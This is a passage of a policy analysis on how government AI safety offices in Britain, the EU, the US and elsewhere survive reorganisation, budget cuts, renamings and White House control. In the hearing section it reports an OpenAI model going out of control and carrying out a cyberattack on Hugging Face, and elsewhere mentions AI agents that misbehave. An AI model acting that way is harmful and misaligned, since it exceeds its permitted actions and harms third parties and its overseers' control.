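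The move had drawbacks. Raconteur reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of the department "a big mistake" that would waste time. The Institute for Government estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million at the start, and more in lost productivity. If experienced testers do leave because of the upheaval, the loss may take a year or more to show.

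A dispute over access to new models soon showed how a powerful host can help a safety unit. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that the institute had confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Narayan said in October that the British government had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers to retain access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the institute had by then resumed testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

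A small independent laboratory could hardly have raised the matter with the White House. But nobody outside the talks knows how much British pressure achieved, and the Americans may simply have finished their own tests. The episode also showed that British testers, whatever body hosts them, depend on foreign companies whose own government can tell them to stop cooperating.

The institute has taken on more jobs since the move. Narayan announced that the institute would work with the culture department and the cyber security centre on ways to contain AI agents that misbehave. Around the start of December, Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. He also offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next meeting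 of the G20, a group of large economies.

All these tasks concern risk, so the office still has a single purpose, but briefing a prime minister takes staff time away from testing models. The government did promise an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The institute now has the prime minister's attention but could lose it if he changed his mind or left office, and he is the third prime minister since the institute was founded three years ago.

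### Promises to put the institute in statute

The institute still has no statutory basis, although ministers have promised one. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a plan to put it on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. The technology news site eWeek reported that the planned AI bill would make it an "arm's length" body. A statute could still leave the institute under a minister's daily control, but arm's-length status would give it some distance from ministers and probably its own board.

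The commitment then faded. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a July 2025 question about whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that by September 2026 the AI bill had not appeared and showed no sign of progress under Burnham.

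Some members of the House of Lords tried to use a different law, on the security of computer networks. Their proposals are in the amendment papers for UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026):

- Baroness Kidron wanted the institute, or the data protection regulator, to be able to bring a small digital company under the rules if it posed an outsized risk.
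- Lord Tarassenko wanted digital companies whose services rely on AI to follow the institute's guidance.
- Baroness Harding wanted the institute to be able to demand further reports after a serious incident.

Any of these three would name the institute in an act of Parliament and make it more awkward to close, but none would guarantee its budget or protect its leadership. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* connects Tarassenko's efforts to the summer's incidents with AI agents. It also notes that the bill lost its own sponsor when the science department closed, and that the culture department took over the bill.

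The government tabled its own amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026) reads it, in the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. If ministers used such powers and asked the institute to do the testing, the institute could get legal access to models but no legal protection for itself.

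*Guardrails for growth*, published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. The committee praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee early access to models, or action when a company disagrees with the government about a risk.

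ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make the institute an independent regulator. This might help it last, since Greasley and Hanretty found that British regulators were less likely to close than expert bodies. But companies now show the institute their unreleased models and discuss the weaknesses it finds, and they might be more guarded with a regulator that could fine them.

### The EU's AI Office

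The EU has combined tasks that Britain has mostly kept separate. The European Commission decided in January 2024 to set up the AI Office inside its department for digital policy, and the office works under that department's annual plan. It began with five units, which covered AI safety, regulation and compliance, research and robotics, innovation policy, and uses of AI for the public good.

The AI Act gives the office's work legal force that no other office in this group has. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties, such as documenting how they built a model. Developers of the most powerful models must also look for and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and models helping people make weapons.

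The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing a lawful request for information. By contrast, a developer can stop cooperating with the British institute without breaking any law.

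The AI Office also has to help European AI companies grow. It might have to investigate Mistral, a French developer that European politicians want to succeed. Carrigan found this kind of mandate the most damaging. It's too early to say whether safety work is suffering, because the office has had its strongest powers for only four months.

As a partial safeguard, the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the office to a systemic risk from a particular model. Managers who wanted to neglect the danger would then have to ignore a warning from people they don't employ. This helps with the measurement problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because outsiders can notice some of the safety work that isn't being done.

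In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI products whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The office would also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would gain these powers from a package meant mainly to help industry, which would also delay the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit.

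European law protects the supervision of AI companies better than it protects the AI Office. If the Commission dissolved the office, it would still have to supervise the companies. But the law can't ensure that the Commission would assign enough engineers to the work or pursue it vigorously.

### The other national offices

The remaining six offices sit inside very different bodies, but almost all of those bodies have a stake in the growth of AI. The table includes the British and European offices for comparison.

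| Office | What the host mainly does | Notable tasks besides testing | Change of governing party since the office began |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Coordinates the government (until July 2026: science and technology policy) | Advising ministers, drafting standards | Yes, in July 2024 |
| European Union | Digital policy | Enforcement, promoting AI | Not applicable; same Commission president |
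| Japan | Promotes information technology and computer security | Coordinating 12 ministries and agencies | No, but new prime ministers |
| South Korea | Develops telecoms, computing and AI technology | Cooperation with industry | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Canada | Industrial policy | Paying for outside research | No, but a new prime minister |
| Singapore | University research | Studying social effects | No |
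| India | Builds up the national AI industry | Coordinating partner institutions | No |
| Australia | Industrial policy | Advising regulators | No |

South Korea's institute belongs to a research organization that develops AI itself, so the testers and some of the builders have the same employer. The testers therefore have expert colleagues, but they may find it awkward to criticize those colleagues' technology. The institute is also the only one of the six that a national AI law provides for. As first published in January 2025, the law allowed the science minister to run a safety institute but didn't require it.

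The agency that hosts Japan's AI safety institute also runs the national examinations for IT workers. Twelve ministries and agencies are involved in the institute, which may protect it if one of them loses interest. But it may also mean that none of them feels responsible for saving it.

Singapore's institute is more distant from ministers than most because it is based in a university. If the government withdrew the title of safety institute, many of the researchers could presumably keep working on similar problems there. But they would still need funding, and IMDA, the agency that gave them the title, both regulates and promotes the digital industry.

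Canada and India have spread their AI safety work across other institutions. A Canadian researcher with a grant from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research might be able to finish a project even if the government closed the safety office. India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a seven-part programme that also pays for computing power, training and start-ups. Safety could easily become a minor part of such a programme, but it could equally benefit from the political popularity of the other parts.

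Australia's institute is too new to have a history worth comparing. Only the British and American offices have removed "Safety" from their names.

France has gone furthest in relying on existing bodies. Its national institute for evaluating AI, launched in early 2025, has no separate legal structure. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a measurement laboratory and a team that studies digital platforms. A government would therefore have very little to close, but few people would notice if the members went back to their other work.

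### What a comparison of these offices can show

None of the nine offices has closed, but that is weak evidence that any of their designs works. By December 2026 they had existed for a combined total of about 21 years. If each had faced the average yearly closure risk of 3.9% in Lewis's American data, the chance that all nine would still be open would be 0.961²¹, or about 43%. At the 7% yearly risk that Greasley and Hanretty found in Britain, it would be 22%.

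Comparing narrow offices with broad ones is much harder. If a broad mandate doubled or halved the risk of closure, researchers would need to see about 65 closures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with equal numbers of broad and narrow offices, according to a standard formula for survival studies. At an average closure risk of 3% a year, nine offices would take roughly 240 years to produce that many, provided governments replaced each one that closed.

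Few of the offices have faced a real political test either. Governing parties have changed in Britain, South Korea and the United States, but the new British and South Korean governments also wanted to lead in AI and had no particular objection to the institutes they inherited. Only the American office has faced a government that openly disliked its predecessor's approach to AI safety.

The comparison also cannot show whether placing an office inside a body focused on economic growth harms its safety work, because almost every office is in one. To find out, researchers would want to compare these with a few offices under a health, environment or interior ministry, whose main job is to protect people.

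Transformer reported that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their new models in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The British institute's narrower mandate could explain the difference. So could its resources, since it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, or Britain's parliamentary system, in which a prime minister can settle an argument between departments.

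Following one office over time avoids some of these problems, because the country stays the same. In three years the British institute has seen a change of governing party and been given a new name, a narrower range of subjects and a new host, and it has tested models throughout. This suggests that a unit can survive the loss of its host when the people in charge want its work. But the institute's funding also grew, and no British government has yet tried to close it.

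## How budget cuts reach a safety function

When a government cuts a large agency's budget, a lower-level official usually decides how much of the cut falls on a small unit inside it. Money for the US AI office passes through the White House, Congress, the Department of Commerce and NIST before the office can hire a tester. Any of them can reduce or delay the money, and the later steps are harder for outsiders to see.

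### The president's request

Each year the president sends Congress a proposed budget for the fiscal year that starts on October 1. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%, along with other deep cuts to science. Congress mostly ignored these proposals, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, and the foundation's budget fell by only a few percent.

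NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would cut the agency's laboratory programmes by $114.7 million, or about 14%, but raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts there. Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The rest would pay for research, published evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". With the extra money, CAISI was supposed to publish eight test reports in 2027 instead of four. But in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

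The same White House request would more than double NIST's AI safety work but cut by about 18% its research on fires and on how well buildings and communities withstand disasters. The submission justifies the AI increase mainly on the grounds of competition with other countries, including America's "technological and marketplace dominance". CAISI's broad mandate probably helped it, because an office that only looked for dangers would have had a harder time making that case to this administration.

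The budget request would also cut NIST's biotechnology programme by about a third. CAISI tests models for biological risks, so even if it gains testers, the cut could remove some of the biotechnology staff who might advise them.

### What Congress appropriates

An appropriation is the law that provides the money. The fiscal 2026 appropriation became law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into that fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

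The figures below are in millions of dollars. The NIST totals come from Gates and Szakal's slides, *NIST Budget Update* (2026), which give no House figures for AI. The AI figures come from NIST's submission and, for CAISI in 2025 and 2026, from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee's plan for 2027 |
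|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for smaller manufacturers | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| All AI work at NIST | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | – |
| CAISI | 10 | 10 | 27 | – |

(The slides put the request for CAISI at $28 million instead of $27 million. NIST also gives the office's existing budget as $11 million, a little more than the $10 million in press reports.)

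NIST's total budget grew by 60% in 2026, but only because members of Congress added $663 million for projects of their own choosing. Funding for the laboratories, which do the research and testing, fell by 1.6%. A unit inside NIST could therefore have had less money even as the agency's total budget grew.

The House committee's plan for 2027 rejects the president's proposal to end the manufacturing programme, which has clients all over the country, but gives the laboratories slightly less than he requested. As in the argument about bridge inspectors and traffic statistics, people defended the part of the agency they used rather than the whole agency.

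In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for the AI office. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way to make the country more competitive.

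Congress has enacted none of these plans, and by November 30 it had passed none of the 12 annual spending bills into law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that another stopgap at current funding levels looks inevitable. The White House and leading members of both parties say CAISSI, as the office is now called, needs more money. But it will probably have to keep spending at last year's rate for some months, without money for the 34 new posts.

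### Why an authorisation is not money

H.R. 9363, a bill to write the office into law, would authorise $20 million a year for it. In an authorisation, Congress permits a programme and often suggests how much to spend on it. The Treasury can't pay out any money until Congress passes an appropriation, which different committees write. If H.R. 9363 became law and Congress then appropriated $10 million, the office would get $10 million.

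Congress can also fund an office that no statute established. It provided $10 million for this one in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, paid out under NIST's general powers.

FedScoop reported that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment in committee to raise the authorisation to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the office would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer's sources also attributed the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million for this office.

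At a hearing in July, Obernolte said the office would eventually need close to $100 million a year. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the office could use more resources. But neither man could provide them, because Obernolte's committee can authorise spending but not appropriate it, and Kratsios's office only advises the president.

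### How the host divides the money

Congress mentioned CAISI in its 2026 agreement, but the wording gives the office weak protection. Federal Budget IQ quotes the accompanying statement, under which NIST should spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, including "up to" $10 million to expand its work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, NIST could follow both instructions while spending $55 million on other AI research and very little on CAISI.

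The law also requires agencies to get Congress's permission before cutting more than 5% of the staff or money supporting a programme, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. How much this protects a small unit depends on what counts as a programme. NIST's budget puts AI in a larger programme on emerging technologies, which received $203 million in 2026. Five percent of that is about $10 million, as much as CAISI's whole allocation. If the rule applied to AI work alone, 5% would be $2.8 million, still more than a quarter of CAISI's money.

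After the president signs an appropriation, NIST doesn't get the funds until officials draft a spending plan, the Department of Commerce and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it, according to Szakal (2025), in *NIST Budget Update*. If the White House didn't get the budget it wanted, this review gives it a second chance to influence spending. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants from the National Science Foundation and about large gaps between its planned and actual spending. He said he didn't know the details, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

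In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, or 75%, compared with 97% of its money for quantum technology and 98% for biotechnology. Slow hiring or late approval of contracts could explain the difference. NIST kept the unspent money and planned to commit $70 million to AI in 2026. But leading AI companies release new models several times a year, so an evaluation that comes a year late may cover a model that few people still use.

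A protected budget line can keep a safety unit's funding intact when its host's budget is cut. Suppose a host with a $100 million budget spends $10 million on a safety unit, then loses $15 million. Without a protected line, the unit relies on the host's general funds. It loses $1.5 million if the host cuts everything evenly, but it could lose all $10 million if managers protect their other work first, and outsiders might not notice. With a protected line, the unit loses nothing and the rest of the host loses about 17% of its budget.

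A budget line also makes the unit easier for opponents to find. A hostile committee could end the unit by changing one number, but it would have to look hard for a unit that appears nowhere in the budget. Lewis found that a budget line made no clear difference to an agency's risk of closure, perhaps partly because these effects offset each other.

A named sum also gives supporters something to campaign for. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations sent House appropriators a letter that cited CAISI's $10 million and asked for more (ARI 2026). The signatories included AI safety groups, two universities and the software company Workday. Much of their argument, like the White House's, was about keeping America's lead in AI.

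### Hiring freezes and layoffs

A unit can lose staff without losing any of its budget. President Trump froze most civilian hiring when he took office in January 2025, and a freeze shrinks offices with high turnover fastest. Kratsios wants experts to join the AI office for "tours of duty", because they could easily earn more in the private sector. (The senior scientists in the 2027 request would get about $169,000 a year.) If an office had 40 people on two-year tours, about 20 would leave each year, so a one-year freeze would halve its staff.

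When an agency eliminates a vacant post, nobody loses a job, but the team can no longer fill it. NIST's laboratories had 2,675 posts in fiscal 2025, but staff worked the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time jobs. The 2026 budget cuts 225 posts (8%) but allows for slightly more work, the equivalent of 2,281 full-time jobs. NIST therefore seems to have removed mainly posts that were vacant for at least part of the year.

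The AI programme was an exception, growing from 81 posts to 93, while fire and resilience research lost 20 of its 193. So NIST passed the cut on to one safety team and spared another. The AI figures cover more than CAISI, though, and the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had lost staff.

The cuts at NIOSH, the workplace safety institute that inherited the Bureau of Mines' safety research, were much more severe. On April 1, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to most of its staff, including mine-safety researchers in Pittsburgh and Spokane. Congress had funded NIOSH for the year and hadn't voted to shrink it. The layoffs were part of a reorganization of the whole department, whose work ranges from health insurance to drug approval.

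A West Virginia coal miner sued over the loss of a programme that screens miners for black lung disease. In May 2025 a federal judge, Irene Berger, ordered the department to restore the division that ran it, because Congress had required the screening by law. The department brought back about 300 NIOSH employees around the time of the order, after Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican senator from West Virginia, had also pressed for the programme. It withdrew many of the other layoff notices in January 2026.

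NIOSH had its own line in the budget, but its staff were cut anyway. The black lung programme recovered first, through a court order, because someone could show that the department had stopped performing a specific duty. The engineers who study roof collapses and explosions had no such order. No law requires the US AI office to test a particular model, so a similar lawsuit on its behalf would be hard to win.

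### The British comparison

Press accounts differ on how much better funded the British institute is than the US office, mainly because they count the American budget differently. In July 2026 Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the US office. It counted $15 million for the US office that year, made up of the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. In November the Associated Press counted only the appropriation and put the American budget at about one eighth of the British one. Both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year.

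The ratio of six better reflects what the two offices can spend now, while the ratio of eight better reflects what they can count on. The American loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading computer systems. Since May 2025 the fund has prioritized projects that repay in full, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI has to repay in full, it will owe a total equal to one year of its funding from Congress.

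On these figures, the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would give the US office about a quarter of the British institute's budget, and the president's request would give it about a third. Only Obernolte's $100 million would put the US office ahead, and that comparison excludes the extra £120 million that the British government has promised its institute. The British institute also has about twice as much money per employee, since its staff is only a little over three times as large. It can therefore spend more on computing and outside research, or pay people better.

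In Britain, ministers agree departmental budgets with the Treasury, often for several years at a time, and Parliament almost never changes the amounts. The government can therefore raise or cut the institute's budget quickly, and Parliament is unlikely to reverse a cut in the way the US Congress can. In the 2023 paper that launched the institute, the government promised to maintain its predecessor's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money.

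### Possible protections

Congress could change "up to $10 million" to "no less than $10 million", a simple improvement that would stop NIST from giving the money to other AI work. But a minimum pushes any cut onto the rest of NIST, including the colleagues the testers rely on, and gives managers a reason to relabel other projects as safety work. It also doesn't guarantee that NIST spends the money on time.

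Multi-year money would let the office sign longer contracts and promise people jobs for more than a year. Canada's institute started with five years of funding. But when the money runs out, further funding depends on one decision, possibly by a government that had no part in the original promise. Legislators can also take back money an office hasn't yet spent. Congress gave the Technology Modernization Fund $1 billion in 2021 and withdrew $100 million of earlier funding in 2024.

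Fees would make the office less dependent on annual budgets, and James and colleagues' results from Britain suggest that this protects an agency somewhat. But many fee-funded agencies sell something people have to buy, such as a driving test. No American law requires an AI company to submit its models for government testing. If CAISSI charged for tests, companies could refuse them, and the office would have a reason to keep its customers happy.

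A compulsory levy on the largest developers would avoid that problem, because a company would pay the same whether or not it liked its results. Congress would have to pass a law to create the levy, and the companies would probably want a say in how the office spent their money. The levy would also need to go directly to the office, because NIST could spend it on something else if it went into the agency's general funds.

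## How an office can be changed without being closed

An office can keep its whole budget and still lose part of its work. Congress gave the US office the same amount each year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026. Between June 2025 and October 2026, without a vote in Congress, the executive branch rewrote the office's mission, removed a director, stopped it from publishing some of its findings and planned for senior staff to answer to the White House.

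### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order by President Biden on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST's general powers allowed this without a new law. The commerce secretary then chose the leaders. Cooper (2024), in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, reported that Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, would be head of AI safety and oversee model testing.

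President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The repeal removed the presidential instruction behind the institute, but NIST could keep running it on the same general powers. For over four months, outsiders did not know what would happen to it. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head when fears of layoffs spread later in February, as Fortune (2025) reported.

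At the end of May the administration was considering a fairly mild change. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the announcement left the office's responsibilities largely the same, and the planned name still included "Safety".

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. He announced the new name and mission "under the direction of President Trump" and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. No statute fixed the office's name or duties, so he could change both by announcement.

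The safety work changed in part. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's list of tasks, CAISI would still make testing agreements with developers and evaluate their models. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control, though the words "such as" do not exclude it. The new tasks included assessing foreign AI and opposing foreign regulation.

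Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argues that the office also changed whom it worked for. The institute's mission had been to advance the science of AI safety with universities, civil society groups and companies, while CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government. But Oduro traces part of the narrowing to the Biden years. At its first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

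### A director removed within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a version closer to the Commerce Department's, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. In either case, the administration didn't need to show cause, because no law gives the director a fixed term.

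The office lost a leader who knew two of the main developers from the inside. The removal may also have made recruiting harder, since many of the people best able to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

### Agreements and reports disappear from view

In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended, but outsiders lost a way to check what the companies had agreed to.

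The president signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

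Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times. But the order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so it gives no agency the job of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If CAISI did less of that testing, the order would not require anyone else to take it over.

The next week, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Cairncross advises the president on cyber policy and doesn't run the Commerce Department, so it is not obvious why CAISI had to obey him. The Information later reported, according to a Reuters summary carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science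 adviser, to manage CAISI jointly with him around April. If so, Cairncross's authority over the office came from that invitation, not from any law.

CAISI kept testing models and passing results to other agencies, so the government still benefited from the work. Everyone else who might have used the results lost out, such as outside researchers and companies deciding which model to buy.

NIST still published at least one report, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, on July 17, 2026, a month after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions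 than American models' safeguards did.

Readers could therefore learn from the same tests how close China was to the United States in AI and how the model could be misused. In this case the office's work on international competition seems to have helped its safety work reach the public. An administration that wants to beat China has little reason to hide the weaknesses of a Chinese model, but it may be more cautious about publishing those of an American one.

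### Influence during the Anthropic dispute

Also in June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Transformer concluded that CAISI had been "sidelined". CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days before the withdrawal, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

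*How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) gives a more flattering account of CAISI's role, based on a single U.S. official who had an interest in making the process look rigorous. According to the official, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more before the models returned on July 1.

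Both accounts may be right. CAISI seems to have had little say in whether to block the models but more in judging whether the repairs worked, a technical question that few others in government could answer.

In July, the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department was a named participant but CAISI, again, was not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

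Fall resigned on July 20. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) called the departure abrupt, but a department official quoted in Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) said everyone had understood from the start that the job was temporary. On that account, CAISI had no permanent head even under Fall. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in early November.

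The halt in publication had no clear end either. By August the White House had designed its voluntary testing framework but had not said what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. That month, members of Congress also began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

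### A second new name

In late September Trump signed another executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs the executive branch to replace "AI" with "SI" as far as the law permits (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). It applies only to official communications and other non-statutory documents (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). The order is probably why CAISI became CAISSI. If a statute had fixed the old name, that name would probably have survived at least in legal documents.

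This renaming changed the safety work very little. The six tasks on NIST's page are almost word for word the same as those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new list also refers to NIST staff in general, where the earlier one named one of NIST's laboratories.

That same day, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that could matter more for the office. They promised to monitor their own models and commission independent outside assessments. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing. One argument for government testing is that a company can limit what an outside evaluator sees or stop using it, but a company can do the same with CAISSI because its agreements are voluntary too.

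### The dispute over reporting to the White House

On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA's version of the story, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press about an informal request that CAISSI officials report to a White House office. Both reports may describe the same change. The change needed no new law, because federal agencies often lend staff to the White House.

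Supporters of the move think it could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is reasonable given the events of the summer, when people in the White House wrote an order on testing AI models that left out the office, even though it is the government's main office for that work. They might have included it if its staff had worked alongside them. Kratsios, who would be one of the office's new bosses, has also told Congress that it could use more resources, FedScoop reported.

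Critics fear that political pressure could lead the office to change or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, made a related objection to the administration's wider approach, which puts the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Toh argues that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

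The record on openness supports the critics so far. In September, Cairncross's office made an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for information. In November, the office declined to release key documents about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Both sides could turn out to be right, because an office can have influence without independence. Presidential advisers might read CAISSI's findings more closely while the public sees fewer of them. That could still prevent some accidents. It would be worse if the testers began to soften their findings before passing them on, and outsiders would have almost no way to notice.

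The office would also lose the daily attention of three of its senior people, when it is already small and its acting director runs all of NIST as well.

### What kept going

The office kept testing models through all of this. Transformer reported in July that Christiano was still head of AI safety. He had stayed through a change of president and a change of mission. The office still had a reputation for having some of the best technical staff in Washington.

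The office also kept publishing advice on how to test models and handle incidents, while the halt was on assessments of particular models. In October 2026 it released guidance, written with two security agencies, on preparing for and responding to incidents while companies train and test models. By early December it was asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, such as making a weapon. Both appear in NIST's list of news. The Associated Press' statement that the office had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

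The difference matters because a guide helps companies that already want to be careful, whereas an assessment can embarrass companies that don't.

### How a survival study would record the case

Lewis counted an agency that carried on in some form as ended only if its name, location and functions all changed together. The US office has stayed inside NIST throughout, so by this rule it has survived.

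| Event | New name? | New host? | New functions? | Result under Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: the institute becomes CAISI | Yes | No | Partly | Survives |
| 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI | Yes | No | Hardly | Survives |
| October 2026: White House reporting | No | For three officials at most | Not on paper | Survives |
| Imaginary: a move to the Department of Energy with a new name and new legal powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ends |

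The last row shows the opposite error. If Congress moved the office to a department with more computing power and gave it a new name and stronger duties, Lewis would record a termination even though the safety work had benefited.

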